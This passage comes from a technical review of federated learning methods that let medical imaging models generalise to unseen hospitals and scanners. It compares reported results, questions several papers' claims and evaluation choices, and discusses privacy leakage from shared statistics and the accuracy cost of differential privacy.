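FedHarmony draws each simulated feature separately, while real features vary together. A site head could therefore learn to tell real features from simulated ones rather than one scanner from another. The shared means also combine patients with different diagnoses, so if the method were used for diagnosis at hospitals with different disease rates, it would weaken features that detect disease, as CORAL does. Sharing separate statistics for each diagnosis would avoid this, but a site with 35 people would have few people per diagnosis from which to estimate them.

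Safari Loaliyan, Ambite and colleagues (2025), in *FedDAPL*, share no feature statistics. Clients train their site heads locally, with gradient reversal, and the server averages these heads along with the rest of the network. A proximal term keeps each local head θ_d,k close to the shared one:

penalty = (μ/2) ‖θ_d,k − θ_d,global‖²

The local head therefore loses what it learned from the other sites more slowly. This study is the most direct test of the harder goal. It used 1,587 brain scans from 15 sites for training and 594 from 19 other sites for testing.

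| Training | Error at the 19 unseen sites (years) |
|---|---|
| Pooled images, ordinary | 5.70 |
| Pooled images, adversarial | 5.12 |
| Federated averaging | 6.25 |
| Federated, adversary without proximal term | 7.28 |
| FedDAPL | 5.62 |

FedDAPL's error was 10% lower than plain averaging's. The paper's text gives 22%, but that figure fits the comparison with the unanchored adversary. The researchers appear to have chosen μ on the same 19 sites, though values of 20, 40 and 100 all gave lower errors than plain averaging. The margin is fragile, because the error was 6.32 years with a different optimiser. The margin was smaller on the collection's official split, where FedDAPL's error was 3.88 years and plain averaging's was 4.14. Another federated method had scored 3.86 on that split.

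They also report that a proximal term on the whole network did much worse, with errors between 8.85 and 9.45 years. But they gave that term weights of 20 to 100, while FedHarmony used 0.01. A penalty that strong may have stopped the network from learning.

### Sharing stain statistics

For tissue slides, Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *FedStain*, argue that means and standard deviations miss part of the difference between laboratories. They add two measures of the shape of the intensity distribution:

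skewness = E[(x − μ)³] / σ³

kurtosis = E[(x − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the values *x*. Skewness measures how lopsided the distribution is, and kurtosis measures how heavy its tails are. In the Camelyon17 lymph-node slides, skewness was 0.41 at one of the five hospitals and −0.90 at another. Each client uploads these statistics for 10% of its images, and the other clients use them to vary the style of their own images and features during training.

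The table gives accuracy in distinguishing tumour from normal tissue, with one hospital or scanner left out of training at a time. MvMidog is a set of patches from four scanners.

| Method | Camelyon17, unseen hospital | MvMidog, unseen scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 67.2% | 81.7% |
| Averaging with proximal term | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| FedAlign (shares feature means and variances) | 91.0% | 83.6% |
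| FedStain | 94.9% | 88.1% |

FedStain beat plain averaging by 27.7 percentage points on Camelyon17, mostly because the baseline was weak. The clients exchanged weights only three times, and plain averaging scored about 56% at two of the hospitals on a two-class task. With a smaller network, plain averaging scored 73.6%. FedStain's margins over the best alternatives, 3.9 and 1.2 points, are better measures of its benefit.

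The paper's explanation of why the method works is also doubtful. The printed procedure standardises a feature, multiplies it by a mixture of kurtosis values and adds a mixture of skewness values. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant can change a distribution's mean and spread but not its skewness or kurtosis, so the altered features don't take on the other laboratory's skewness. Sharing skewness and kurtosis did beat sharing means and standard deviations on MvMidog, by 88.1% to 84.7%, perhaps because it produces larger random changes.

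### Does success at participating hospitals carry over?

Zhu and colleagues used five datasets that were not part of training to test seven methods that produce a single shared model. They conclude that a method's performance on unseen data is strongly tied to its performance at the participating clients. As a check, the last column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the rank correlation between the two across the seven methods.

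| New dataset | Plain averaging (Dice) | Best method (Dice) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, retinal vessels | 0.634 | 0.664 | 0.89 |
| IOSTAR, retinal vessels | 0.640 | 0.724 | 0.89 |
| MSD, prostate MRI | 0.822 | 0.843 | 0.26 |
| Kvasir-SEG, polyps | 0.721 | 0.742 | 0.75 |
| BUS, breast ultrasound | 0.744 | 0.745 | −0.04 |

The link is clear for retinal vessels and fairly clear for polyps, but weak for the prostate and absent for ultrasound. Much of the paper's argument depends on one method, FedLWS, which shrinks the averaged weights by a different factor in each layer. FedLWS did best on the first three datasets, but its Dice score on the new polyp images was 0.207, compared with an average of 0.736 at the participating polyp clients. The proximal method had almost the same average at those clients, 0.738, and scored 0.730 on the new images. Good scores at participating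 hospitals are a reasonable first filter, but they did not predict FedLWS's low score on the new polyp images.

### When a client is not one environment

A hospital is one client for legal reasons, but it may run many scanners. In the benchmark's retinal task, the client DR-Hagis has 40 images from three cameras, and FedBN gives it one set of normalisation layers for all three. DR-Hagis was the only one of the six clients where FedBN did clearly worse than a network trained only on the client's own images (0.696 against 0.704). One small client is weak evidence, but this result would be expected if the layers were averaging over cameras.

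A harder case is the earlier example of two hospitals with equal disease rates, each using one scanner model on its wards and another in its clinic. Matching disease rates between the hospitals would change nothing, because the rates are already equal. Each hospital's model would learn the scanner shortcut from its own images, and averaging the models would preserve it. But each hospital has two scanners, so it can compare them without outside data, and it can rebalance by scanner or train an adversary locally.

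FedDAPL's experiment similarly depends on each client having data from several sites. It grouped the 15 training sites into five clients of three, so each local site head had three sites to distinguish. It did not include the case that motivates the method, in which each client has only one site and the site head's task is trivial.

Other experiments split one environment into several clients. FedStain divides each hospital or scanner into two clients with different mixtures of tumour and normal tissue. Each Camelyon17 client therefore receives statistics from seven other clients, including one from its own hospital. The test remains fair because the researchers leave out whole hospitals. Leaving out only one client would have kept the other client from that hospital in training.

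Splitting data among more clients need not reduce accuracy much in itself. *FedUDG* (Ren, Gan and Yu, 2026) used everyday pictures in several styles, such as photographs and sketches, and divided each style among up to four clients. Accuracy on an unseen style was 86.6% with one client per style, 86.2% with two and 85.6% with four. It fell to 84.3% when the four clients also had different mixtures of classes.

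### What the shared statistics reveal

All these methods keep the images at the hospital, but that doesn't guarantee privacy. Ren and colleagues point out that a server may be able to reconstruct training records from model updates alone. They add that studies in this field typically argue that a method is private or test it against a few attacks, without proving any limit on how much information leaks.

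FedDG shares the most information. Phase retrieval, a technique from crystallography, can sometimes reconstruct an image from its amplitude spectrum alone when the object has a blank border, as many scans have, so Liu and colleagues are too confident in arguing that nobody can do this. In a simpler attack, anyone who already has a copy of a patient's scan can calculate its spectrum and look for it in the bank. A match reveals which hospital the patient attended.

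Dinsdale and colleagues say that a mean and standard deviation contain no identifying information about individuals, which holds for a single report from a large group but not always for repeated ones. Suppose a site reports a feature's mean as 0.40 for 35 people and, after one more person joins, as 0.42 for 36, using the same network. The new person's value must be 36 × 0.42 − 35 × 0.40 = 1.12. FedHarmony's network changes from round to round, which makes this calculation harder, but it would work if a site reported its statistics with the final network and did so again after one person joined.

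Statistics also reveal facts about the hospital. The mean of a feature that detects disease well is close to the hospital's disease rate. Someone who knows an anonymous laboratory's slides could identify it from skewness values as different as 0.41 and −0.90, although no one can reconstruct an image of tissue from them.

With *differential privacy*, clients cap each training image's influence and add random noise to guarantee that including or excluding one image changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. Ren and colleagues measured how much this reduced performance on their seven-class set of everyday pictures.

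| ε | Accuracy on an unseen style |
|---|---|
| No formal limit | 86.6% |
| 16.94 | 56.7% |
| 8.46 | 42.3% |
| 5.66 | 24.5% |

Even the weakest of these settings lowered performance by 30 percentage points, and it allows a factor of about 23 million, which guarantees almost no privacy. Medical networks may do better or worse, since the noise matters less when each client has more images. The guarantee also covers only single images, so it is weaker for a patient with ten scans, and it doesn't hide a hospital's disease rate or the make of its scanner.
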